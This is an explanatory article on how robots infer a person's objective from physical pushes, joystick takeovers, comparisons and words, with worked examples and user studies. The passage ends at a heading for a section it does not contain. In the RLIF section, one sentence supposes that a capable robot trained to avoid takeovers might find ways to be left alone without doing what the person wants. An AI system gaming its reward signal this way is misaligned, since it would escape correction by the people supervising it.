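# Pushes, takeovers, comparisons and words as evidence of what a person wants from a robot

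## Why would a push on a robot arm be evidence of what a person wants?

A robot that works near people usually follows an objective that an engineer wrote in advance, but the people beside it often want something slightly different. Researchers who study learning from human feedback try to close that gap while the robot is in use. When a person reacts to what the robot does, with a shove or a spoken word for example, the robot treats the reaction as evidence about the objective it should have had. Each way of giving feedback is a channel.

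*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) uses an example that recurs in later work. A robot arm moves a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table and carries it so high that the mug would break if it slipped. The person can object by pressing the arm down by hand while it continues with its own plan, which is a push. They can take over the controls, perhaps with a joystick, and steer the mug for a stretch, which is a takeover. They can say "lower". Or they can let it pass and later watch recordings of two motions and pick the better one, which is a comparison. The complaint is the same each time, but the robot receives a force, a stream of commands, a word, or a choice between two videos.

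### The push as a disturbance

The usual controller for an arm that people may touch makes no use of the complaint. Hogan (1985), in *Impedance Control*, proposed that a manipulator should follow its commanded motion and also have a "disturbance response", a set relation between how far something displaces the arm and how hard the arm presses back. The arm then behaves as though a spring and a damper tied it to a point moving along its planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, write the relation in a form that comes to this:

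inertia × acceleration error + damping × velocity error + stiffness × position error = the person's force

Each error is the difference between what the arm is doing and what the plan prescribes. The designer chooses the inertia, damping and stiffness. If the person holds the arm at a steady distance from its path, only the stiffness term remains. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a constant downward push of 20 newtons lowers the mug by 10 centimetres. When the person lets go, the force on the right-hand side falls to zero, the stiffness term pulls the arm back, and the mug is too high again. To keep the mug low, the person has to keep pressing until it reaches the table.

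Losey and colleagues list arms that engineers have built to react to contact in other ways, by stopping, going slack, moving in the direction of the force or re-timing their motion. In every case the arm keeps its original plan. The same is true of much newer robots. *CHIP* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, divides learned controllers into those that resist outside forces and those that yield to them. In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to yield when something pulls its wrist or torso, by turning or stepping if necessary. Its command doesn't change while it yields, and it resumes the task after release. If it was copying a recorded motion, it rejoins at the point the recording has reached by then.

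Engineers have good reason to build arms that yield, because they are safer to stand next to. Bajcsy and colleagues keep an impedance controller underneath their own method, but they object to what such arms do after the person lets go.

### The push as information

Their argument assumes that the person knows what they want. The robot chose its path because that path scored best under its objective. If the objective were right, the person would not have gone to the trouble of pushing the arm off that path. The push therefore means the objective is probably wrong somewhere, and its direction is a clue to where.

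The argument assumes that the push is deliberate, but people also bump into robots by accident. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) describes an arm that uses neural networks to tell accidental contacts from intentional ones. It backs away from accidental contacts and complies with intentional ones. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, reports a system that makes the same distinction using motor currents together with force readings at the end of the arm. Without some such filter, a robot would infer preferences from accidental contact. Losey and colleagues accordingly claim that physical interaction is informative when it is intentional.

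Their first user study tested whether a robot can learn from intentional pushes. Ten people worked with a seven-jointed arm that began each task with a wrong objective, so it tilted a cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. In one condition the arm learned from pushes during the task, and in the other it used impedance control alone. Learning significantly reduced the force people applied, the time they spent pushing and the error in the resulting motion. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood what they wanted, participants gave the learning arm 5.1 on average and the other arm 1.7. They did not find the learning arm any easier to predict. The experimenters had shown everyone the desired motion beforehand and told them to correct the robot towards it, so every push was deliberate. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot can use intentional pushes, but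 it did not measure how often pushes in a kitchen are intentional.

Even a deliberate push may not show the path the person would have liked best. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume only that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced, since it may just be an acceptable recovery from a bad position. They add that people's decisions to step in do not always match whether the robot is failing. A push also usually changes several things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, any of which could have been the person's aim.

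### From the mug to a probability

To use a push as evidence, a robot needs a way to score motions. A trajectory is the sequence of positions the arm passes through between cabinet and table. A feature is something measurable about a trajectory, such as its length or the mug's average height. The score, called the objective or reward function, is a weighted sum of these features, and only the person knows the weights.

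Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot considers only two candidate objectives. The short-path objective deducts 10 points per metre travelled, regardless of height. The low-mug objective deducts the same 10 points per metre travelled, plus 15 points per metre of average height above the table. The robot plans a trajectory 1 metre long at an average height of 40 centimetres. Pressing the arm down would give a trajectory 1.1 metres long at an average height of 20 centimetres. Under the short-path objective, the plan scores −10 and the lowered path −11, so a person with that objective would leave the arm alone. Under the low-mug objective, the plan scores −16 and the lowered path −14, so a person with that objective would have a reason to push.

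Before any contact the robot has a prior, meaning a probability for each candidate; say 20 percent for the low-mug objective. Bayes' rule updates it. The robot multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability that someone with that objective would have done what this person did, then rescales the results to sum to one. What the rule requires is a model of how people act on their objectives, and nearly all the work on these channels uses the same one:

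P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

This is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational. It assumes that people usually choose the better option, and do so more often when the difference between the options is larger. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably they choose well. At β = 1, a person with the low-mug objective pushes with probability 0.88, and a person with the short-path objective pushes with probability 0.27. One push therefore raises the robot's probability for the low-mug objective from 20 percent to 45 percent, and a second raises it to 73 percent. At β = 3, a single push would raise it to 84 percent. At β = 0, people choose at random, so a push is equally likely under either objective and the robot learns nothing from it.

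That last case, where β is zero, corresponds to the view that a push is a disturbance. Losey and colleagues observe that treating the person's force as random means giving every force the same probability, whatever the objective. An impedance controller with no learning therefore acts as if β were zero. In this sense, the two camps disagree about the value of β, which experiments can estimate and which may differ between a shove and a spoken word.

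Two of the toy calculation's assumptions are questionable. The first is that, given the objective, the second push is independent of the first. A person who pushes twice at one fault may be making a single correction, so *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) reasons about connected pushes together. The second assumption is that pushing takes no effort. If that were true, not pushing would also be strong evidence, and an untouched arm would lower the probability of the low-mug objective from 20 percent to about 4 percent. But the person may be busy, or may not think ten centimetres is worth getting up for. Losey and colleagues include a penalty for effort in the person's reward.

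Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula for a person who settles for options that are good enough. Among all patterns of choice whose average reward comes within a given margin of the best, the exponential one has the greatest entropy, so it makes the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a smaller β. *LESS is More* (2020) illustrates a known flaw in the formula with two equally good paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The model gives each a probability of one half. If we add two more paths on the right that hardly differ from the one already there, the probability of going left falls to a quarter, although nothing about the person has changed. This is a problem for pushes in particular, because there are endless ways to press an arm down that barely differ from one another.

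### What the person chose among, and what it meant

As the obstacle example shows, a choice has a probability only relative to a list of alternatives, called the choice set. A robot also needs a grounding, a rule that translates each piece of feedback into trajectories, because the objective can score only trajectories, not a word like "lower". Jeon and colleagues show that a choice set and a grounding are enough to apply the same formula to a wide range of human behaviour, including switching the robot off. Their catalogue covers pushes, comparisons and language but not takeovers, so the last row below is built by analogy with its entry for demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot the whole task.

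| Channel | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Push: the person presses the arm down | Every displacement of the arm they could have made at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the displaced point, with the same start and end |
| Comparison: the person picks the recording with the lower mug | The two trajectories shown | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Utterance: the person says "lower" | The instructions the robot treats as possible in this task | All trajectories that fit the words, each equally likely |
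| Takeover: the person steers the mug close to the table | Every trajectory they could have steered | The steered trajectory stands for itself |

Comparisons are the only channel where everyone can see the options the person chose from. For pushes, takeovers and words, the robot's designer has to guess what else the person might have done. But a comparison is evidence only about the ways the two recordings differ. If both show the robot carrying the mug at 40 centimetres, picking one reveals nothing about the height the person wants.

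The grounding of a push is also a guess, because the person moves the arm at only one moment and the robot must infer the rest of the path they had in mind. Moving only the touched point would leave a kink in the path, so the usual method spreads the displacement to neighbouring points. An update rule then shifts the weights towards the features of the new path.

A robot can avoid interpreting words too literally by considering the choice set, the set of things the person could have said. Jeon and colleagues give the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could satisfy by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, which gives a robot that includes that sentence among the options less reason to accept the literal reading.

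The takeover row simplifies the most. A takeover need not involve a remote control. In *PAKT* (2026), the operator holds down a button to pause the robot's policy (its rule for picking the next action) and can then guide the arm by hand. This looks like a push, but the policy is no longer contributing, so the person alone determines the resulting path. Whether it is the path they wanted depends on which paths they were able to steer. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) imagine a user with a joystick whose best attempt at carrying coffee still spills three quarters of it. The robot considers whether the user wants the cup upright or wants the coffee spilled. If it assumes that the user could have produced any trajectory, then most of the supposed alternatives spill less, and for any β above zero it infers that the user meant to spill. They prove that, for a perfectly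 rational person, overestimating the set of trajectories the person could choose from can at worst make the robot certain of the wrong objective, while underestimating it can at worst cause the robot to learn nothing. They recommend erring toward underestimation, by comparing what the person did with similar or clumsier versions of it.

### How the idea developed

Compliant control came first, with Hogan's work in 1985, and *Impedance Control via Generalized Output Regulation* (2026) still lists it among the prominent approaches to physical interaction. The idea of inferring an objective from behaviour developed separately. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning, and Pieter Abbeel and Ng extended them in 2004. These methods took complete demonstrations and learned from them afterwards. By 2015 Ashesh Jain and colleagues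 had a robot that could learn when a person merely improved on its trajectory, although it only used what it learned on the next attempt. In 2017 Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot infer the objective during the task, so that a push on the way to the table could change the rest of that trip. Researchers had been learning from people's preferences since at least 2011, often by fitting the robot's behaviour directly to their choices. Also in 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues and Paul Christiano and colleagues each used comparisons to recover a reward function. Jeon and colleagues brought these lines of work together in 2020. Researchers are still adding new channels. Ngui and colleagues, for example, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the laptop.

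## How does a robot turn a push into a changed objective?

The toy calculation with the mug compared only two candidate objectives. On a real arm, each weight can take any value, and the robot needs an answer while the person's hand is still on it. Bajcsy and colleagues found a way to estimate the weights that quickly in 2017, and Losey and colleagues gave the full account in 2021. The exact problem is far too slow to solve, so they simplify it until the robot only has to do a little arithmetic for each feature. Most later work on pushes starts from the resulting rule or from an objection to one of the simplifications behind it.

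### The objective as a hidden state

The problem, stated exactly, is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can measure the position and speed of its joints but not the weights in the person's objective, and each push is evidence about those weights. A push is an unusual observation because it also moves the arm and takes effort from the person.

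The noisy-rational model connects pushes to weights by assuming that, for given weights, the probability of a push grows exponentially with how well the rest of the task could go after it. To use the model, the robot would have to compute the best possible future for every set of weights it considers. Losey and colleagues cite a toy problem with a four-number state that solvers available in 2017 could not solve exactly within a second. The state of a seven-jointed arm has fourteen numbers, a position and a speed for each joint, not counting the weights.

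The researchers simplify the problem by having the robot plan as if it will know the true weights at the next moment. This separates planning from learning, so the robot plans the best motion under its current estimate and revises that estimate whenever someone pushes. It never moves in order to learn, whereas a robot that solved the exact problem might sometimes dip the mug a little to find out whether the person approves. It also never counts on the person's help, which the researchers wanted because a robot should not rely on people to move it.

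They also plan trajectories instead of policies. An exact solution would supply an action for every situation the arm could get into. Here a planner finds one high-scoring path from start to goal, and an impedance controller follows it. This is fast enough, but someone who likes the path and wants the arm to slow down near their face has no good way to communicate that. Both papers concede that handling preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring what the person intended.

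### From a force to an intended path

To ground a push, the robot constructs the path that the person presumably had in mind:

intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × force

The robot represents the force as a list with one entry per time step, all zero except the entry for the moment of the push. Multiplying this list by A⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix the designer chooses, spreads that entry over the neighbouring time steps. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path.

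Suppose the plan has five points between a fixed start and a fixed end, and the person pushes at the middle one. One common choice of A penalises differences between neighbouring points. With this choice, a push that moves the middle point down by 30 centimetres also moves the points beside it down by 20 and the outer two by 10. If A were the identity matrix, only the middle point would move, leaving a kink in the plan.

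The construction comes from Losey and O'Malley's *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). They wanted the bend to feel natural to the person pushing. Human reaching movements keep jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, low, so Losey and O'Malley chose the bend that best balances giving way to the force against adding jerk. They also kept position and velocity unchanged at both ends of the bend so that the person feels no jolt there. With a large μ, a light touch reshapes the path, and as μ approaches zero the person can hardly change it.

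The force alone doesn't determine which A is right. Bajcsy and colleagues report using one based on acceleration, while the 2021 account of the same project describes one based on velocity. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) treat the choice of A as a guess about what the person meant, and they compared several guesses in simulated rooms. Spreading the correction widely helped the robot learn in simple rooms but could hinder learning in cluttered ones, because a wide bend also changes the path's distance from objects the person wasn't thinking about, and the robot then draws conclusions about those objects too. In a user study, people named a point on the path and then moved the slack arm to where it should have been. They often found the spread-out version closer to what they had in mind than the version that moved one point, particularly in uncluttered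 scenes.

### From an intended path to new weights

With an intended path in hand, the robot can apply the noisy-rational model to whole trajectories:

P(intended path) ∝ exp(score of intended path − λ × (distance from planned path)²)

The first term makes pushes that improve the path more likely. The second is a proxy for effort, since bending the path further takes a harder push, and λ sets its weight. The model therefore doesn't assume that people will drag the arm all the way to their ideal path.

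To turn this expression into a probability, the robot should divide it by its total over every path the person could have intended. No one can compute that total in real time. The researchers use Laplace's method, which estimates such a total from its value near a peak, and they take the robot's planned path as the peak. The result is:

P(intended path) ≈ exp(score of intended path − score of planned path − λ × (distance from planned path)²)

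This shortcut amounts to treating the plan as the best available path whatever the person's weights are, even though the push is supposed to be evidence that it isn't. With the exact total, very large weights would fit a gentle push badly, since someone who cared that much would have pushed harder, but with the approximation, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow in the direction of the push. The prior, a bell curve centred on the robot's starting weights, therefore has to limit the weights. Its width depends on a constant, α.

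The robot now looks for the single most probable set of weights. The score is a weighted sum of features, so the sum to maximise is

weights · (change in features) − (weights − old weights)² / 2α

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the change in its feature and adding up the products. The effort term has disappeared because it does not depend on the weights. Setting the slope to zero gives the rule:

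new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

The constant α thus both describes how unsure the robot was of its starting weights and sets how far each push moves them.

Losey and colleagues point out that the formula matches an earlier rule from coactive learning, which Jain's group had used on robot arms, if the intended path is the plan with one point moved. It also matches a version of maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, if the intended path is treated as a new demonstration. Losey's group added the derivation from a hidden objective and applied the formula continually while the arm was moving.

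If the person doesn't push, the planned path and the intended path are identical, so the difference between them is zero and the weights don't change. The robot therefore learns nothing from the absence of a push, which the toy calculation treated as evidence. This prevents the robot from misreading someone who is merely busy, but it also means the robot can't learn whatever a watchful person's inaction might have revealed.

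The size of the push matters too, since a harder push bends the path further and changes the weights more. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, object that people are bad at choosing the size. The closer the robot gets to what the person wants, the easier it is to overshoot. Suppose someone wants the mug at a height of 20 centimetres and minds errors above and below equally. If the mug is at 40, any downward push shorter than 40 centimetres helps, but if it is at 25, the push must be shorter than 10. Their method uses only the direction of a correction, and assumes that it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction in which the score improves fastest. Half of all possible corrections qualify, however close the robot already is. Each correction rules out a region of possible weights, with no need for an intended path, and Jin and colleagues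 prove that the estimates converge. In a user study with two simple games, people succeeded more often and with fewer corrections than with methods that depend on size.

### When one push changes two features

In this example, α is 1, features run from 0 to 1, and the robot's weights for height and tilt start at zero, so neither affects its plans. The person presses the mug down and accidentally tips it.

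| Feature | Planned path | Intended path | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Tilt | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The negative weight on height is correct, because the person wants the cup low, but the positive weight on tilt is a mistake that makes the robot score a tipped cup above a level one. Under the new weights, the original plan scores −0.225 and the intended path, which tips the cup, scores −0.1125. The person really wanted a path just as low, with the cup no more tilted than in the original plan. That path scores −0.135, so the robot ranks it below the one that tips the cup. Unless another feature prevents it, the planner will tip the cup further than the person's hand did.

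To correct this, the person has to notice it and twist the cup back. If the next push reduces the tilt from 0.25 to 0.10 without changing the height, the tilt weight returns to zero. Losey and colleagues also try updating only the weight of the feature that changed most, which would have kept the tilt weight at zero from the start. *QuickLAP* (2025) added language to the push and more than halved the error in the learned weights on one manipulation task.

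The rule also gives the robot only a single best estimate of the weights, with no measure of uncertainty, so the robot acts as though that estimate were certain. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a coffee cup away from a laptop near a table. The robot learns to avoid both, although the person may have wanted the coffee to pass over the table. A robot with a full probability distribution over the weights would be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table.

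They recover the missing uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. A matrix that the robot recalculates after each correction replaces α, so uncertain weights can move further than well-established ones. They simulated 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the arm's starting point, along with users who gave imperfect, biased corrections. The filter approached the true weights faster than the plain rule did. Once the corrections have stopped, the robot can also plan for the worst plausible weights, which in this example means staying away from the table as well.

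### Replanning, or keeping the bent path

After each update, the planner looks for the best path under the new weights, and the impedance controller starts following it. If the push continues, the robot bends the new path, updates the weights again and replans, all within the same task.

Losey and colleagues replan from the original start to the goal, although planning only from the arm's current position would save computing time. If every plan began at the current position, the arm would never be off its path, so it would not resist the person's push. The person would then have no way to feel where the robot was trying to go, or to judge whether it still needed correcting.

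To test how much the shortcuts worsened the robot's performance, they simulated a point moving in a plane, with a person who wanted the cup closer to the table. One version of the robot used the update rule. Another kept a probability for each of two candidate weights and planned using both. They measured regret, which is how far the score of the actual motion fell short of the best possible score. When the simulated person behaved as the noisy-rational model predicts, normalised regret was 0.62 for the rule and 0.55 for the fuller method. Both did far better than impedance control when the simulated person just guided the robot back to the desired path. These results support using a single estimate and an approximate likelihood, at least for a problem this small. But the fuller method also planned as if the weights would soon be known, so the comparison cannot show how much the robot loses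 by never moving in order to learn.

In Losey and O'Malley's 2017 method, the robot skips the weights and adopts the person's intended path as its new plan. In their experiments on a haptic device, a handle that pushes back on the user, people used less force and produced better movements than with impedance control alone. But the push changes only one stretch of the plan, after which the device returns to its original path.

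Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the robot carries coffee over a laptop and the person wants it to go around. Both robots bent the path in the same way after each push. One kept the bent path, and its changes accumulated piece by piece. The other used the bend to update the weight for the laptop and then replanned the whole route. It learned to avoid the laptop after four pushes and followed the desired path by itself from then on. Overall it needed fewer pushes and less effort. (One sentence in the paper reverses the result for effort, but the figure caption and the conclusion agree that learning took less.)

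Storing a changed weight is more useful than storing a bent path, because the weight applies to any path through any scene in which the robot can measure the feature, while the bent path is only a list of positions in one room. If someone pushes the mug down over one table, a robot that updates its height weight will also carry the mug low over a second table without another push. The same weight might also help with later tasks, but Bajcsy and colleagues wrote in 2017 that how and when to carry learned objectives over to new tasks "remains open".

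Mistakes generalise in the same way. The robot that learned an objective favouring tilted cups will tilt them over the second table too, whereas an accidental bend in a path affects only that stretch. Even a correct inference may be too broad, if the person wanted the mug low over the first table only because it has a stone top. Learning an objective therefore helps when the features match the person's reasons, but it can do more damage than bending the path when they don't.

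### Learning against impedance control, with people

The ten-person study described earlier, which Bajcsy and colleagues first published in 2017, tested this complete method. Each participant used both the learning arm and the impedance-only arm, and the researchers varied which came first. After a practice task in which the arm came too close to them, participants did each of the three cup-carrying tasks twice with each arm. Each run lasted 15 seconds.

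The reductions in force, contact time and cost that came with learning each had a p below .0001. Here cost means the difference between the robot's motion and the ideal one on the feature that needed correcting. Participants then rated both arms on seven-point scales, on which higher is better throughout:

| What participants rated | Impedance | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < .0001 |
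| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | < .0001 |
| It worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 | < .0001 |
| Its responses were easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | .82 |
| Its responses were not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | .37 |

Participants' comments fit the lack of any gain in predictability. One said that after a hard enough push the learning arm would "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. The impedance arm springs back, which is easy to understand, even if it is annoying. On the second attempt, people did marginally better with the impedance arm and no better with the learning one. The researchers take this as a hint that impedance control is easier to get used to.

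These are large effects for ten people, but the test conditions were favorable. The experimenters had to choose the "true" objective themselves in order to measure cost. Participants were therefore reproducing a path they had just seen and did not have to work out what they liked. All ten had technical backgrounds, though none had used this arm before.

The setup also ruled out the mistake in the worked example. In each task the robot had only two features, path length and the one that needed correcting, and one adjustable weight was enough to describe what the person wanted. A clumsy push could change that weight by the wrong amount, but it could not teach the robot anything about another feature. The learning robot beat an arm that cannot remember a push, which shows that learning from pushes is worth doing. The researchers tested only in simulation whether this rule is better than simply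 keeping the bent path.

### Pushes that make sense only together

Under this rule, a robot combining several pushes treats each one as separate evidence about the same weights. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* describes a case where this fails badly. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag on the other side, without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing either arm towards the right spot changes the distance between the arms and distorts the bag, so the person then moves the other arm to restore its shape. Taken alone, the first push looks like evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

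The robot could instead wait until all the pushes are over and judge the final path. That would be too late to help with the current task, and the final path may still be misleading. Because the person had to alternate between the arms, some stretches of the path have the right position and others have the right shape, but no stretch has both.

The 2021 method scores the whole sequence instead. For each candidate objective, it adds up the scores of the paths that followed each push, weighting recent paths differently from earlier ones, and subtracts the total effort. It then compares the result with the best achievable for that objective in the same number of pushes. A squeeze followed by a repair comes close to the best possible sequence for someone who wants the bag moved and intact, because no single push could have done both. The simple rule lost this comparison when it took the robot's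 own plan as the peak.

Nine people tried the sequence method on two real arms, five times each, with three candidate objectives for the robot to choose from. It picked the right objective 82 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for judging only the final path and 31 percent for treating pushes as independent, which is about as good as guessing. Results varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 22 points for the sequence method. In a separate online simulation with 15 people, judging the final path worked about as well as the sequence method when there was one robot to correct but much worse when there were two, so the benefit of the sequence method depends on whether the person can fix everything at once.

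Finding the best possible sequence means searching over when to push as well as how, which is too slow to do during the task. The researchers therefore ran this search beforehand for a short list of candidate objectives and stored the answers. The simple rule needs no such list, and its weights can take any value.

Wang and Fitzgerald also use the moments before a correction begins as evidence. In one version of their model, they assume that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they step in, and they turn this into comparisons between earlier and later moments. On 876 corrections from 120 people, these comparisons were good for forecasting when someone would intervene, while comparing the corrected path with the one it replaced was better for inferring the person's goal. However, the participants paused the robot and supplied their own path, so the robot did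 not have to reconstruct the rest of the path from a single force.

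## What does a takeover tell a robot that a push does not?

Strictly speaking, Wang and Fitzgerald's participants were taking over. Besides the path, a takeover shows the robot how fast the person moved, when they stepped in, and when they were content to let go.

Suppose an arm takes 200 steps to carry the mug from the cabinet to the table. At step 120 the mug is heading for a laptop, so the person takes over with a joystick. They steer for 30 steps, then hand control back to the robot's policy, which finishes the job. This run contains three kinds of evidence: the decision to step in at step 120, the 30 actions the person took, and the 170 steps they left to the robot. Existing methods use different combinations of the three, and nearly all of them train the policy directly, without estimating the weights of an objective.

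### Copying the 30 actions

The oldest way to train a policy from a person is behavioural cloning, which copies the actions in complete demonstrations. A small error can take the robot somewhere no one demonstrated, where it makes larger errors. In 2011 Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which an expert gives the action they would take in the states the robot itself reaches. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected in *HG-DAgger* that this is awkward for a human driver, because if their steering reaches the wheels only some of the time, the car seems to lag and they start to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger the person decides when to take control and keeps sole control until they hand it back.

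From the mug run, the robot keeps 30 pairs, each made up of what it observed and what the person did. It adds them to its earlier data and retrains the policy to minimise

sum over the person's steps of mismatch(policy's action, person's action)

where the mismatch could be the squared distance between the two commands. The other 170 steps never enter the training data.

Kelly and colleagues used the moment of takeover only to set a threshold for risky situations, which helped them evaluate the finished policy but played no part in training it. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the robot logs how much they disagree whenever someone takes over. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of this log. In simulated driving, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often when it started above the threshold as when it started below it.

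They also drove a real car past simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. They caution that this is too little driving for statistical confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October, still lists HG-DAgger first among methods in which humans decide when to take over, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

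Its weakness is that the 30 actions show how to rescue a mug that is already heading for the laptop, but not how to keep it from heading there.

### Using the steps the person let pass

In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, put the other 170 steps to use. They assume that the person finds some behaviour good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays within that range, and steps in as soon as it strays. The robot learns a cost Q for each action in each state and picks the cheapest action. A threshold B separates what is good enough from what isn't. Applied to the mug run, their method gives these constraints:

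| Steps | Constraint | Loss if the robot violates it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–104 and 150–199, which the person let pass | Q ≤ B | Q − B |
| 105–119, just before the takeover | Q > B | B − Q |
| 120–149, under the person's control | The person's action costs less than any alternative | The excess cost, summed over the alternatives |

When B is zero, a cost of 0.3 at step 60 adds 0.3 to the loss, but the same cost at step 110 adds nothing. A constant weights the last row relative to the other two.

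Someone has to decide how many steps before a takeover the method should treat as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 because their controller plans 15 steps ahead, so a car that ends up in a bad position has usually been heading for it for about that many steps. A robot arm carrying a mug might need a different number. Spencer and colleagues report that a poor choice makes the method behave more like HG-DAgger.

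Spencer and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with the new method, using a human expert and a one-tenth-scale car at a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger avoided collisions sooner, after 223 samples of human control, compared with 311 for the new method. But its policy weaved because it had learned largely from abrupt recoveries. Its steering jerkiness was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human. They also prove that a policy can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that need recovery.

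What the robot can conclude from being left alone depends on the supervisor. In simulation, the researchers varied how readily the expert stepped in. Learning slowed when the expert was very strict, because the robot couldn't make the mistakes it needed to learn from, and when the expert was very lenient, because the robot was hardly corrected at all. A distracted supervisor would be worse, since the robot would treat any mistakes they missed as good enough. The researchers asked their expert to be as consistent as possible, but not all supervisors are that consistent.

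### Using only the moment of takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, drop the assumption that the person's actions are worth copying. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver has spotted the danger correctly, but the car should learn to avoid getting into that position rather than to slam on the brakes.

They use reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes entirely from the timing of takeovers:

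reward = −1 for the step just before a takeover, 0 for every other step

In the mug run, step 119 gets a reward of −1 and the other 199 steps get zero. The robot maximises the expected sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the penalty counts as −0.83 at step 100 and −0.37 at step 20. Earlier steps therefore get less of the blame, and nobody has to pick a cut-off such as 15 steps. The 30 human actions stay in the data to show what happens when the arm moves that way, but the robot is not told to copy them.

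This works only if the timing is informative. Luo and colleagues tested that with simulated experts, who stepped in 95 percent of the time when their own action would have been better than the robot's by some margin, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. One task was to rotate a pen in a robot hand, where a strong expert scores 100. The robot scored 64 when the expert supervising it could score only about 10. With takeovers at random moments it scored 28, and HG-DAgger scored 29. On a simulated hopping robot, random timing came much closer to informative timing, averaging 91 against 109, so the importance of timing varies with the task.

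The researchers also derive a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. For DAgger, the bound grows with the expert's shortfall as a performer. For RLIF, it depends on the expert's shortfall as a performer or as a judge, whichever is smaller. This formalises the idea that people can often recognise bad driving without being able to drive well. However, the simulated experts judged the robot using a value function trained for the task, and when the researchers made that function less accurate, the policy got worse. They also tested the method with a human operator and a real arm. After six rounds and about 20 minutes of practice, the arm inserted a peg every time, and after seven rounds it unfolded a cloth 95 percent of the time.

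A robot trained this way is trying to be left alone, and a capable one might find ways to achieve that without doing what the person wants.

### Modelling why the person stepped in

Why did the person step in at step 120 and not at step 60? Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, answer with an explicit model of the decision. The person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and steps in if the difference is worth the effort:

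P(step in) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

The number c represents effort. Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 1 becomes 0.84. Statisticians call this a probit model. The full version averages over the actions the person might take, which follow the noisy-rational model with β set to 1. It uses what the person expects the robot to do, because they have to decide whether to take over before the robot moves. MILE trains a second neural network to represent this expectation.

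According to the model, the harder a robot is to take over, the less it should conclude from being left alone and the more from a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's action at step 60 is either nearly right (0.2 worse than the person's) or clearly wrong (2 worse). If c is 1, the person lets the step pass with probability 0.79 when the action is nearly right and 0.16 when it is clearly wrong, so letting it pass favours "nearly right" by 5 to 1. If c is 3, the probabilities are 0.997 and 0.84, and letting it pass favours "nearly right" by only 1.2 to 1. A takeover at step 60 would favour "clearly wrong" by 4 to 1 when c is 1 and by about 60 to 1 when c is 3.

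MILE trains on both parts of the record:

loss = λ × (error in predicting takeovers, over all 200 steps) + (1 − λ) × (improbability of the person's actions, over their 30 steps)

Korkmaz and Bıyık set λ to 0.5. In the noisy-rational model with β at 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The policy they are training already provides those probabilities, so they don't need to estimate each action's value separately. Both terms therefore improve the policy, and even an uneventful step contributes to its training.

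Ten people supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit a block through a hole. MILE's model predicted their takeovers better than a plain neural network did, and better than always guessing that no one would step in. In another test on the same task, with one supervisor, MILE reached 80 percent success after four rounds of three runs each, while HG-DAgger and similar methods barely improved. In simulation, MILE did as well as or better than the other methods, but the simulated humans used MILE's own model to decide when to step in, which gave it an advantage.

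### Turning a takeover into comparisons

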